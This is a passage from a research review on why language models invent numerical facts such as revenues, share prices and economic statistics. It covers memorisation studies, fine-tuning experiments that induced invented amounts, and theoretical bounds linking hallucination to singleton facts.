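The yearly hallucination rate can rise even when wrong figures become rarer. Llama 3 70B was correct for about 6% of companies in 1995 and 54% in 2017. Suppose that it gave a wrong figure for 47% and no figure for 47% in 1995, and a wrong figure for 37% and no figure for 9% in 2017. The hallucination rate would then rise from 50% to 80%. The paper's finding that models hallucinate more about recent years therefore mostly means that they are less likely to decline to answer when they don't have the right figure.

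Shah and colleagues suggest that models are more confident about large companies and recent years. This would fit the biography experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, in which models became overconfident about unknown people after learning facts about others. Thousands of stock quote pages could likewise make a company's name familiar without stating its revenue. Whether a model then declines to give a figure also depends on whether its training rewarded guessing.

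A model can abstain more reliably without recalling more figures correctly. On a smaller sample of 8,600 questions, GPT-4.5 was about as accurate as GPT-4o but had a lower hallucination rate for the most recent years. By this measure, GPT-4.5 more often gave no figure when it lacked the right one.

### Share prices

Share prices change every trading day, so recalling one requires much more detailed memory than recalling a yearly revenue. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) tested GPT-4o on month-end share prices, using a new random sample of 50 companies from each of five size groups every year. The model's training data ended in October 2023. The table compares the smallest and largest groups, with the proportion of unanswered questions calculated from the paper's counts.

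| Period and company size | Average error | No price given | Right direction since last month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 to September 2023, smallest | 24.7% | 36% | 43% |
| 1990 to September 2023, largest | 11.3% | 19% | 61% |
| 2014 to September 2023, smallest | 15.2% | 2% | 49% |
| 2014 to September 2023, largest | 3.2% | 0.1% | 80% |
| October 2023 to December 2024, smallest | 97.8% | 67% | 30% |
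| October 2023 to December 2024, largest | 27.3% | 47% | 46% |

GPT-4o's answers about the smallest companies from 2014 onwards look most like invention. It gave a price 98% of the time, but its prices moved in the right direction from one month to the next only about half the time, which is no better than chance. The answers seem to reflect the rough price level of such shares, with the rest invented. For this group, the model's stated confidence was also almost uncorrelated with its error (−0.03), so it didn't help identify wrong answers.

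The model declined to answer more often when it had less information, both for older prices and for those after its training data ended. But it still gave a price for a third of the questions about the smallest companies' prices after that date, and its answers were off by 98% on average. The prompt's request for "a precise answer" may have made it less likely to decline.

Models do much better on famous companies. In *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 averaged 85.37% on questions about prices between January 2022 and June 2023. One question was about NVIDIA's closing price on 15 March 2022, which was $229.73. An answer within 1% earned a full point and one within 3% earned half a point, so an average of 85.37% means that at least 71% of the answers were within 1%. Share prices often move by less than 3% in a day, so a model could earn half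 a point by recalling the previous day's price.

*Deficiency of Large Language Models in Finance* (Kang and Liu, 2023) tested whether models could give the prices of 70 shares on four dates in 2022. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 declined every question. Llama 2 7B Chat answered them all, with an average error of $6,380. Hardly any share costs that much, so a few absurd answers probably account for most of the average. But even with cents ignored, only 2.7% of its answers were correct.

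Kang and Liu praise the GPT models for abstaining. But these prices were probably not in the models' training data, which Lopez-Lira and colleagues say ended in September 2021 for early versions of both. The test therefore shows that the models abstained on unknown prices, but not whether they would also have abstained on prices they had memorised. Given one worked example, Llama 2 wrote a correct request to a price database every time. A lookup is a much better remedy for invented share prices than more memorisation.

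### Economic statistics

National statistics are among the most widely repeated figures on the web, and models recall some of them almost perfectly. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that GPT-4o recalled monthly US unemployment rates from 1990 to September 2023 with an average error of 0.03 percentage points. Over the same period, its average error for the monthly change in the number of jobs was 66%, although a percentage error can be huge when the true change is close to zero. Over the last 108 months, that average error was 0.00%.

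In the Federal Reserve study *Total Recall?* (2025), Crane, Karra and Soto tested Claude Sonnet 3.5 on quarterly figures going back to the 1940s. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. The errors below are root mean square errors in percentage points, which give extra weight to large misses.

| Statistic | 1950s | 1980s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
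| Inflation | 1.46 | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| GDP growth | 3.68 | 2.36 | 1.07 |
| Growth in industrial production | 13.45 | 5.25 | 2.60 |

Claude's figures followed booms and recessions but missed many of the quarter-to-quarter swings in GDP and industrial production. Its larger errors for early decades may not mean that it had memorised less about them, because the economy fluctuated more then. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that GPT-4o's average error on GDP growth was only 0.15 points. They appear to have asked for growth over a full year, which is steadier than the annualised quarterly rate that Crane and colleagues used, so the two results are not directly comparable.

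Statistics offices revise GDP for years after the first estimate, and Claude's answers seem to mix the versions. When Crane and colleagues asked for the fully revised figure, the mixture that best fitted Claude's answers was 59% revised figure and 41% first estimate. When they asked for the first estimate, the best fit was 66% first estimate and 34% revised figure. If the first estimate was 2.0% and the revised figure 3.0%, Claude's average answer to a question about the revised figure would be about 2.6%, which the statistics office may never have published. However, an average of ten replies could also come out at 2.6% if some gave the first estimate and others the revised figure. The individual replies would show whether Claude gives an in-between figure or alternates between the two real ones.

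Crane and colleagues did not measure abstention. Their early prompts led to many ranges and missing answers, so they told the model to always give a single figure. It gave one even for 2027, although its training data ended in April 2024. For most of the statistics, its errors roughly doubled over the year before that date. Crane and colleagues suggest that news reports on those months already existed but books and academic papers did not. The same delay could explain why the revenue scores fell for 2021 and 2022.

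Instructions can also lead a model to withhold a figure it has memorized, so a refusal is weak evidence that the model lacks the figure. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o in both the system prompt and the question to use no information from after 2010, it declined 38 of 51 questions about later GDP growth. When only the system prompt contained the instruction, the model declined one question, and its other answers were off by an average of 0.05 points.

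These strong memories make it hard to test whether models can forecast. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) therefore tests models only on figures that statistics offices have not yet released. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, 2026) found that ChatGPT's inflation forecasts for past dates were about as accurate as those from standard methods, but its real-time forecasts were largely inaccurate and stale.

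### Tables memorised word for word

Some models can reproduce whole tables. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on datasets stored as plain text, with one row per line and commas between the values. They used four tests:

- continue the table from its first rows
- supply the next row after several rows from a random place in the table
- fill in one distinctive value, such as a measurement with many decimals, given the rest of its row
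- supply the first token of the next row

Both models could continue the opening rows of all six popular datasets, including passenger records from the Titanic and measurements of iris flowers. GPT-4 could also reproduce random rows from four, so it had essentially memorised those tables. Neither model could do this for two larger datasets, on US incomes and Californian housing. Five open models could usually reproduce only the opening rows, except for the iris data. Bordt and colleagues point out that the opening rows often appear in programming notebooks, so they probably occur many more times on the web than the rest of the table.

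The source of recalled flower measurements is much clearer than the source of recalled revenues, because people don't write out 150 flower measurements in prose. Number-heavy text can teach a model exact values if copies of it are common enough. A share price on a single quote page isn't repeated that often.

GPT-3.5 could also generate new rows for the California housing data when given only the dataset's name and column headings. The rows weren't copies of real ones, but they had realistic locations and the right correlations between columns because the model had learned the table's general patterns. A user who asked for the actual data and got rows like these would find it very hard to tell that they were fabricated.

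Bordt and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the values of a financial series for 20 days and asked it for the next one. For the NASDAQ share index, its typical error was 0.07% in 2020 and 1.30% in 2022, after its training data ended. The 2022 result was slightly worse than repeating the previous day's value, which would have given an error of 1.20%. The accurate predictions for 2020 must therefore have come largely from memory.

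### How often a fact appears

Market value is an indirect measure of how often a model has seen a company's figures, because large companies get more news coverage and more people read their filings. Shah and colleagues found that models were also more accurate for companies whose filings people viewed more often and whose shares more customers of the trading app Robinhood held. But none of these is a direct count of the training pages that state a company's revenue.

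*NanoKnow* (2026) counts the documents in FineWeb-Edu that contain the answer to each of a set of general-knowledge questions, then tests small models trained on that data. The models were more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in more than 50 documents as when it appeared in 1 to 5. Frequent answers may also be easier to guess, so repetition might not account for the whole difference.

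For larger and newer models, the best evidence comes from academic references. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the works existed and were relevant. This formula, fitted to 16 of the models, accounts for 60% of the variation in quality on a scale from 0 to 1:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

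P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of academic works on the topic, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. By this formula, making a model ten times larger improves its references as much as having about 1,600 times as many works on the topic. Rare facts remain difficult even for very large models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works.

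The smallest models often produced references from a template. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different publication years. Smith and colleagues caution that they didn't test numerical quantities and that the number of works on a topic is only a rough proxy for how often the topic appears in the training data. The pattern may well hold for revenues too, but the coefficients would probably differ.

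*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on 1,094 questions about little-known facts that have more than one documented version, as revised statistics do. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters recalled every version 5.48% of the time on average, compared with 52.38% for the best open model with more than a trillion parameters. The tests of revenues and share prices described above cover only models released up to early 2025, so newer models may recall more of those figures.

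A model can also store a rare fact without being able to recall it when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that models stored facts from rarely viewed and popular Wikipedia pages at similar rates but recalled those from rarely viewed pages much less often. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) found that recall can depend heavily on how a request is worded. For one model trained only on statements, changing the end of a request from a colon to "is" raised accuracy on capital cities from 0.2% to 81.4%. The same pattern appeared for populations and birth years. Recall improved as more of the words just before the answer matched the training text.

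This could be worse for tables, since a question about Ostwick's population in 2021 looks nothing like the row "Ostwick 13,067 13,902". Adding more copies of the same table might help less than adding one sentence that states the figure.

### Tables or prose as the source

We can't tell from these studies how much worse models would recall revenues and prices if developers deleted number-heavy pages. A large company's revenue appears in the tables of its annual report, in the press release and in newspaper articles, and companies with many pages of one kind usually have many of the others, so the effects of each kind are hard to separate. A fair test would need a model with public training data, such as OLMo, and separate counts of how often each figure appears in tables and in sentences. Testing the model on figures that appear only in tables would show whether it learns anything from those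 pages that it can recall.

Stock splits may help show where GPT-4o learned share prices. When a company splits its shares, financial websites usually reduce all its earlier prices in proportion, so a price table for Apple now lists much lower prices for the 1990s than newspapers printed at the time. GPT-4o's prices for Apple since 1990 were 35% too low on average, while its average error for Meta, which had not split its shares, was only 0.4%. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest that older prices make up a smaller part of the training data. But adjusted prices would also produce errors in this direction if the researchers compared the answers with prices as traded. After GPT-4o saw the previous two months' prices, which reveal the right scale, its average error for Apple fell from 36% to 6%, though staying close to those prices would also have reduced the error. If its wrong answers match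 the adjusted prices, it probably learned many of them from tables of past prices like the one on the longer Halvorsen page, which most of the filters described earlier would delete.

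## Invented amounts after fine-tuning on financial text

When a model recalls a wrong revenue figure, it is hard to tell where the number came from. Summaries are easier to study because the model must have invented any amount that the source neither states nor implies. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Xiaodong Li and Peiwei Liu took a model that almost never invented amounts and trained it for a few hours on synthetic financial text. It then invented an amount nearly every time the source contained none. The study's evidence for how often this happened is convincing, but its explanation of why is less so.

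### Three versions of one model

Li and Liu started with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a chat model from 2023 that had already been through post-training. They used QLoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They had three kinds of training data:

- about 1,000 style examples, in which the model summarises a financial text or lists its key points or risks
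- about 500 questions and answers on accounting and finance
- about 2,000 calculations, such as growth rates and margins, based on tables filled in from templates

One version of the model trained only on the style examples, and another trained on all three kinds. Both then summarised 240 passages, 160 of them synthetic and 80 from annual reports filed by US companies. Half of the passages contained no absolute amounts, although some had percentages. The table shows how many summaries a program flagged for an invented currency amount.

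| Passages | Number | Original model | Style examples only | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, no amounts | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Real, no amounts | 40 | 1 | 36 | 28 |
| Synthetic, with amounts | 80 | 0 | 47 | 76 |
| Real, with amounts | 40 | 14 | 36 | 34 |
| Overall rate in the paper | 240 | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |

(The rows for the first two models add up to 6.3% and 82.9%, so the paper's totals for them are slightly off.)

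The abstract gives 98% for the model trained on all three kinds of data, but the paper's counts come to 218 out of 240, or 90.8%. The appendix mentions an earlier version of the study with fewer synthetic passages, and the 98% is probably left over from that version.

The original model's 5.4% is mostly false alarms. Fourteen of its 15 flagged summaries were of real passages that stated amounts, and Li and Liu found the model had copied those amounts correctly. The program may also have wrongly flagged summaries from the other two models, so the passages without amounts give the cleanest comparison. On those 120 passages, style training raised the number of summaries with an invented amount from 1 to 116.

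Models can misstate figures from real financial reports even without fine-tuning on financial text. In *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization*, Cao, Raman and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 and Claude 2 hallucinated about 5% of the time when using numbers from long annual reports. In some of these errors, the model attached a real number to the wrong item.

In one of Li and Liu's examples, the source text contains a 142% rise in data-centre revenue but no amounts. The original model repeated the 142%. The style-trained model left it out and reported revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13% and operating cash flow of USD 1038 million. Style training still improved other skills, such as listing key points. The automatic score for that task rose from 3.8 to 4.9 on a five-point scale, while the score for summaries fell from 4.7 to 1.6.

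### Did arithmetic training make it worse?

Li and Liu conclude that teaching the model to calculate made it invent more amounts, but their counts only partly support this. The whole increase in flagged summaries, from 82.5% to 90.8%, comes from the synthetic passages that state amounts. On real passages, flagged summaries fell from 72 to 62 out of 80. The researchers also added the finance questions and the calculations at the same time, so their separate effects are unknown. The paper reports no summaries from a version trained only on calculations, which got 32% of 50 test problems right to within 1%, compared with none for the original model.

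The model trained on all three kinds of data also had 3,500 training examples instead of 1,000. To separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of their content, Li and Liu trained another version on 3,500 style examples. It invented amounts in 64.6% of its summaries, a lower rate than either of the other two models.

They warn against reading this as better restraint. On all 27 synthetic passages they inspected, this version repeated one sentence pattern until it ran out of space, which left less room for inventing anything. The repetition must also inflate the 26-point gap between this version and the model trained on all three kinds, because it makes the 64.6% artificially low, though they say the gap is unaffected.

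### The recurring amounts

The fine-tuned models kept inventing the same amounts. Li and Liu call this template injection, meaning that a model inserts memorised values regardless of the input. The table shows how many of the 240 summaries contained each phrase. The original model's summaries contained none of these phrases.

| Phrase | Style examples only | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| "operating cash flow of USD" | 97% | 80% |
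| "USD 3.3 billion" | 37% | 2% |
| "USD 1033 million" | 28% | 0% |
| "USD 138 million" | 18% | 27% |
| "USD 1.3 billion" | 14% | 24% |
| "USD 1038 million" | 14% | 0% |
| "USD 1011 million" | 0% | 50% |
| "USD 1.8 billion" | 0% | 17% |
| "USD 1111 million" | 0% | 12% |

As further evidence, the paper reports that 84% of the style-trained model's summaries with a template phrase had an invented amount, compared with none of those without one. But only four summaries lacked a template phrase. The comparison is also partly circular, since "USD 3.3 billion" counts as a template phrase and, if it isn't in the source, also as an invented amount. "Operating cash flow of USD" counts as a template phrase even when the correct number follows it. On synthetic passages with amounts, all 80 of the style-trained model's summaries contained a template phrase, but 33 had no invented amount.

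The paper calls the recurring amounts memorised, but it reports no search for them in the training data and does not establish that they were there. It also leaves open where the model learned the templates. It is unclear whether the style examples contained amounts, since the appendix says they were designed to eliminate "confounding numerical cues". The scripts that generated the data are public, so other researchers could check.

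*HALoGEN* (2025), a study of hallucinations across many tasks, did make this kind of check and found that, in one set of 49 responses, 65.3% of the checkable invented terms also appeared in the pretraining data. For Li and Liu's amounts, searching the fine-tuning examples would be more informative, because "138 million" is bound to appear somewhere in a large web corpus.

### A default guess instead of a memory

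The amounts suggest another explanation. The eight in the table contain only the digits 0, 1, 3 and 8, which would be odd for a collection of memorised financial figures. Li and Liu also used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. A model with no information about the cash flow would then write the same number every time, even if that number had never appeared in its training data.

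Suppose the cash flows in a training set are spread evenly between USD 1,000 million and USD 1,999 million. Without evidence from the source, the best prediction is a 1 followed by three digits, where each digit from 0 to 9 has a probability of about 10% in each position. If the model gives 0, then 1, then 1 a slightly higher probability of 11% each, greedy decoding will write 1011 every time, even though the model's probability for that number is only about 0.13%. This explanation fits the earlier finding by Shao and colleagues that Mistral-7B writes too many 1s when its predictions are uncertain, but it does not account for the 3s and 8s.

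Sampling from the model's probabilities, instead of always taking the top token, could distinguish the two explanations. A memorised amount would keep coming up, while a default guess would vary widely between samples. Filtering out the pages that contain a memorised amount might stop the model from producing it, but filtering out particular amounts would not remove a default guess.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, showed that models do learn such defaults. If a model can't work out the answers to some training examples, it can still lower its loss by learning which answers are common among them. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, with the answers to unfamiliar ones split evenly between B and C. The model's predictions on unfamiliar test questions moved towards the same even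 split, while on familiar questions it still favoured the right letter.

### Training on unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at recalling facts it already knows. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) reported that models learn new facts slowly during fine-tuning, and that wrong answers increase in proportion to the new facts learned.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They trained it on 8,000 facts it could already recall and 8,000 it could not, then tested it on other facts it could recall before the training. Accuracy on these peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When they trained it only on facts it could already recall, accuracy stayed high.

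Kaplan and colleagues taught models the countries of invented places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes as names. With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points for the realistic names and by at most 4 for the codes. The researchers' explanation is that a model represents similar names in similar ways, so an update that links Bergadena to Greece also makes the model slightly more likely to place Milan in Greece. If pretraining works the same way, listings for thousands of obscure towns could interfere with known facts more than pages of part numbers would.

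Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found similar damage to numbers. They taught a small model the birth years, death years, degree subjects and universities of invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about some of them. When all the questions were about people the model knew, its accuracy on known people's birth years was 54.9%. When the birth-year questions were about people it had never seen, that accuracy fell to 25.2%, while accuracy on death years fell only from 65.0% to 61.8%.

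After such training, the model paid less attention to the person's name and relied more on the surrounding words. The damage spread mainly to questions with similar wording, whether or not they meant the same thing. A model that completes a familiar phrase regardless of who the question is about would behave much like Li and Liu's fine-tuned models. Li and Liu did not measure attention, however, so this link is a guess.

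These studies count a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model previously gave the right one. They do not measure whether the model became less likely to respond "I don't know", which is closer to what went wrong in the financial summaries.

### Examples without a number

Fine-tuning does not always lead a model to invent amounts. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter chat model with QLoRA, to write reports on faults in rotating machinery. It found no fabricated quantities in 200 reports. The training examples came from a detailed prompt with eight rules, so the model may have learned from them to keep to the evidence. But the model had evidence to draw on for those reports, which makes the test easier than summarising a passage with no amounts.

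The content of the training examples probably matters more than the method. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) notes that models learn to hallucinate from training summaries that contain details missing from the source. Cleaning up such examples reduced hallucination by up to 26.8% on a set of news summaries.

Training examples can also teach a model to abstain. When Kang and colleagues replaced the training answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that reply to unfamiliar test questions. When they used the same number of "I don't know" answers without regard to familiarity, the model did not learn to tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones.

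Training on calculations also seems to need unanswerable examples. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained models on competition mathematics with a method that rewards correct final answers. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, said "I don't know" to 30% of unanswerable word problems before this training and 8% afterwards. When the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, the share rose to 85%. The same change raised the share from 9% to 99% on unanswerable factual questions.

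Accuracy on school mathematics was five points lower when the training data included the unanswerable problems. Shi and colleagues tested answerable questions only in mathematics, so their results don't show whether the model also started refusing factual questions it could answer. Even so, the result suggests a simple addition to Li and Liu's training data: passages that contain no amounts, paired with summaries that give none, and calculations that lack a necessary number.

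### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Dang and colleagues provide some evidence that continued pretraining, in which the model predicts more text, can cause this damage as well as ordinary fine-tuning. In their largest run, accuracy on known people's birth years was 81.7% when the new text was about known people, but 13.0% when the birth years in it belonged to unknown people. In a run with a tenth of the data, accuracy fell only from 65.5% to 56.0%.

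But their text consisted of short questions and answers, and every birth year in it was new. When Dang and colleagues kept some known birth years in their fine-tuning data, accuracy fell slowly at first and dropped sharply only when unknown ones dominated. This suggests that a small share of tickers and listings would do much less damage. Every fact is also new to a model at the start of pretraining, yet models learn many of them.

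Li and Liu's rates are even less likely to carry over. Fine-tuning concentrates its data at the end of training, and their synthetic examples were probably much more uniform than web pages. They also tested only one model, which is small and old by 2026 standards. A newer model might invent amounts less often, or invent ones that are more plausible and harder to detect. Mixing the style examples into ordinary web text at shares of 100%, 10% and 1% would show how quickly the effect fades as their share falls.

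The general pattern is more likely to carry over to web pretraining than the rates. If the style examples always had a number after "operating cash flow of USD", then, like quote pages, they gave the model no reason to omit one. But Li and Liu started with a chat model that already avoided stating an amount when it had none to report, and their fine-tuning removed that behavior. Models see web boilerplate before post-training, so developers still have a chance to correct any habit it leaves.

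## Why models trained on correct data still invent figures

Even if developers removed every wrong number from the training data, a base model would still invent some figures. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a lower limit on how often this happens. The limit applies to any well-calibrated model and depends on how many facts appear only once in the training data. Post-training can take a model below the limit by teaching it to abstain, but the leading models of late 2026 differ widely in how often they abstain.

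### Estimating how many facts are missing

Kalai and Vempala consider arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as who ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday and where. In their simplified setting, each training document states at most one such fact, every statement is true, and all documents are independent samples from the same source. The trained model then generates documents without a prompt.

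Some of the source's facts will be missing from the training data. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how often they will come up by treating each training statement as if it were new and checking whether its fact appears anywhere else in the set. A fact that appears only once is called a singleton. If a fifth of the training statements contain singletons, about a fifth of new statements from the same source will contain facts that the training set lacks.

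A calibrated model reproduces this pattern, so about a fifth of its own statements will also be new. But it can't tell which new statements are true, and there are far more plausible falsehoods than facts, so nearly all of them will be false. Kalai and Vempala prove that, for at least 99% of training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

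where n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are usually tiny. The proof also assumes that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others. Calibration here concerns whole statements, not single tokens. Statements that the model considers about equally likely must appear in real text as often as the model predicts.

The model could memorise all the singletons. They matter because they show how much else is missing from the training data.

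The argument does not apply to facts that usually appear several times in the training data, such as the titles of published articles, or to facts that follow from rules, such as 572 being less than 120,523. Models can still get these wrong for other reasons, such as limited capacity. On the Halvorsen quote page, the price change can be calculated by subtraction, but the closing price of a little-known share on one day is an arbitrary fact that may appear only once.

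### Writing is at least as hard as judging

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the argument to prompts and "I don't know" answers in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They started from the idea that a model that writes only true statements could also be used to judge whether a statement is true.

Suppose half of a test set consists of real statements from the training source and the other half of random falsehoods. There are V possible true statements and E possible falsehoods. The judge calls a statement true if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Then

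error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − V/E − δ,

where δ is the difference between how often real text and the model's own text score above that threshold.

The proof divides the model's falsehoods into those above the threshold and those below it. Twice the judging error rate is the share of real statements below the threshold plus the share of all falsehoods above it. Each falsehood above the threshold has a probability greater than 1/E, so these falsehoods make up at least as large a share of the model's text as they do of all falsehoods. The share of the model's text below the threshold is within δ of the share for real text. True statements below the threshold make up at most V/E of the model's text, because each has a probability of at most 1/E, and the rest of the text below the threshold is false. Adding the two groups gives the formula.

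If the training data lacks Halvorsen's closing price for some day, the model can only guess whether 41.55 or 41.23 is correct, with an error rate of one half. Doubling that rate gives 1, so almost every price it writes for that day will be wrong.

Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining. If real text scored above the threshold more often than the model's own text, training could lower the loss by raising every probability already above the threshold. They cite tests in which GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. But the tests were multiple-choice, as Kalai and Vempala acknowledge, so they are only indirect evidence that models are calibrated when they write whole statements.

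### A worked example with share prices

Suppose the training data contains 100 million statements of share prices on given dates, and 20 million of them give a price that appears nowhere else. The version of the limit for prompts is

error rate ≥ S/N − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where S is the number of singletons, N the number of statements, and E the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If each price could have any of 1,000 values, E is 999 and the limit is 0.200 − 0.002 − 0.015 = 0.183, minus δ. A perfectly calibrated base model would therefore give a wrong price for at least 18% of questions. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20.1% in this case. It could do so by memorising every price in the data and guessing evenly among the possible values for the rest.

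The singleton rate is the share of statements, not of distinct facts, that appear only once. Suppose there are 25 million distinct prices, of which a fifth appear once and the others ten times each. That makes 205 million statements, and the 5 million singletons are only 2.4% of them. Kalai and colleagues blur this distinction when they write that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, base models should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

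The 18% limit applies only when users ask about each company in the same proportion as the training data mentions it. If the web mentions Apple's share price a thousand times as often as Halvorsen's, users must also ask about Apple's a thousand times as often. People who ask mostly about small companies will get more wrong answers, because more of the prices they want are missing from the training data. The limit does not apply to prices that the user has pasted into the prompt.

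Share prices are also only partly arbitrary. A model that knows the prices on 9 and 11 March can probably estimate the price on 10 March to within a dollar, which leaves about 100 possible values for the cents. With E at 99, the limit is still 16.5% for exact prices, but most of the errors would be small, and many would count as correct under the 10% margin that Shah and colleagues used for company revenues.

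### Objections and replies

*Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, points out limits of the original framework, including that it defines a "fact" as any statement that belongs to the training source. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it is true. This matters little for figures, since a price picked from 1,000 possible values is rarely right by luck.

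The original framework also has no prompts. The 2025 version adds them, but assumes that the training data consists of questions and answers, with the questions in the same proportions as users ask them. Kalai and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic, and expect error rates to be even higher when the assumption fails. They make the same point about the assumption that all training statements are true, since models also repeat falsehoods from their data.

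Kalai and colleagues dispute the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and responded "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. It would also be badly calibrated in the sense of the theorem, because ordinary text contains far fewer admissions of ignorance. The limit therefore holds for base models trained to imitate text, but post-training can change that behaviour.

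### Experiments with repeated facts

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often each fact appeared. They first trained very simple models, which predict each item only from the one before it, on film records listing the actors, title, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of the models' records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. The models must have been far from calibrated at the upper end, or the share would have been close to 100%. They found that the exact relationship varied between models and datasets, so the singleton rate can't predict a particular model's error rate.

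They then fine-tuned four small language models on 10,000 biographies of invented people, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. They measured how often the models wrote false statements without a prompt, which they call hallucination, and how often the models incorrectly completed a prompt such as "[Name]'s birthday is". Both happened less often when the singleton rate was lower.

Next, they deliberately made the models overconfident about some facts by repeating a small random subset of the training examples, for instance 5% of them ten times each.

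| Model | Repetition at the end of training | Repetition at the start |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | Hallucination fell by about 40% | Little or no change |
| T5-Large | Hallucination fell | Little or no change |
| GPT-2 Medium and Large | Hallucination rose | Hallucination fell by 8–10% |

Repeating examples at both stages didn't help any of the models. Most chatbots share GPT-2's basic design, so the GPT-2 results are more relevant to them, and the 40% in the paper's abstract is probably too optimistic.

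The repetition also did not teach T5-Small more facts. Its accuracy on prompts stayed about the same, while accuracy in the run without repetition kept improving slowly. The model seems to have hallucinated less because it wrote about familiar facts more often. Miao and Kearns warn that such a model may favour the repeated facts when it writes freely. Writing about Apple more often would not help someone who asks for Halvorsen's share price.

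Miao and Kearns say their results challenge removing all duplicates. But they repeated true biographies, while many duplicates on the web are footers and listings. Developers can get the benefit of repetition without keeping those copies by deduplicating first and then repeating selected pages, as the K2-V2 developers did. Miao and Kearns suggest that repeating the singletons would work better than repeating random examples, but they did not test this.

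Deduplication can also turn a price that appeared on eight sites into a singleton. This does not raise the theoretical limit, which covers any procedure that starts from the original text, including one that first removes copies. The relevant singleton rate is therefore the one before deduplication. In practice, though, models learn a fact only after training on it many times, so removing copies can still lead to more errors.

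### Training against likely falsehoods

*PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) attributes many factual errors to common facts crowding out rare ones. If "Brand A shoes are red" appears 1,000 times as often as "Brand B shoes are blue", a model may learn to write "red" after "shoes are" regardless of the brand.

To fix this, they lowered the probability of the popular wrong answers while teaching the right ones. For each type of question, they collected the 20 wrong answers the model gave most often. They paired each correct answer with five of these and trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. They combined this with ordinary next-token training on the correct answers. The table shows accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many rare facts.

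| Base model | Before | Next-token training only | DPO only | PretrainRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.05% | 29.97% | 9.67% | 37.69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.32% | 38.53% | 13.08% | 48.61% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.66% | 13.40% | 15.68% | 50.16% |

DPO alone made all three models less accurate. Liu and colleagues explain that when the right answer has a very low probability, DPO mostly lowers the wrong answer's probability instead of raising the right one's.

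The models appear to have been trained on the same questions used to test them. The scores therefore show how well the models learned those facts, not whether they invented fewer answers to other questions. The training also weakened some other abilities. Qwen3-4B's score on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, fell from 71.8 to 66.1, although the paper describes no noticeable overall decline.

The method should work best when a model often repeats a few wrong figures, such as the "USD 1011 million" that Li and Liu's fine-tuned model put into half of its summaries. It would probably help less with share prices, because the model spreads its probability over hundreds of values and suppressing any one of them would have little effect.

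Liu and colleagues argue that teaching models to say "I don't know" hides errors instead of fixing them and can make models decline to answer too often. This criticism is fair when the model has seen the fact but can't recall it. But if a price is missing from the training data, the model can't learn it and should either look it up or abstain.

### Why test scores reward guessing

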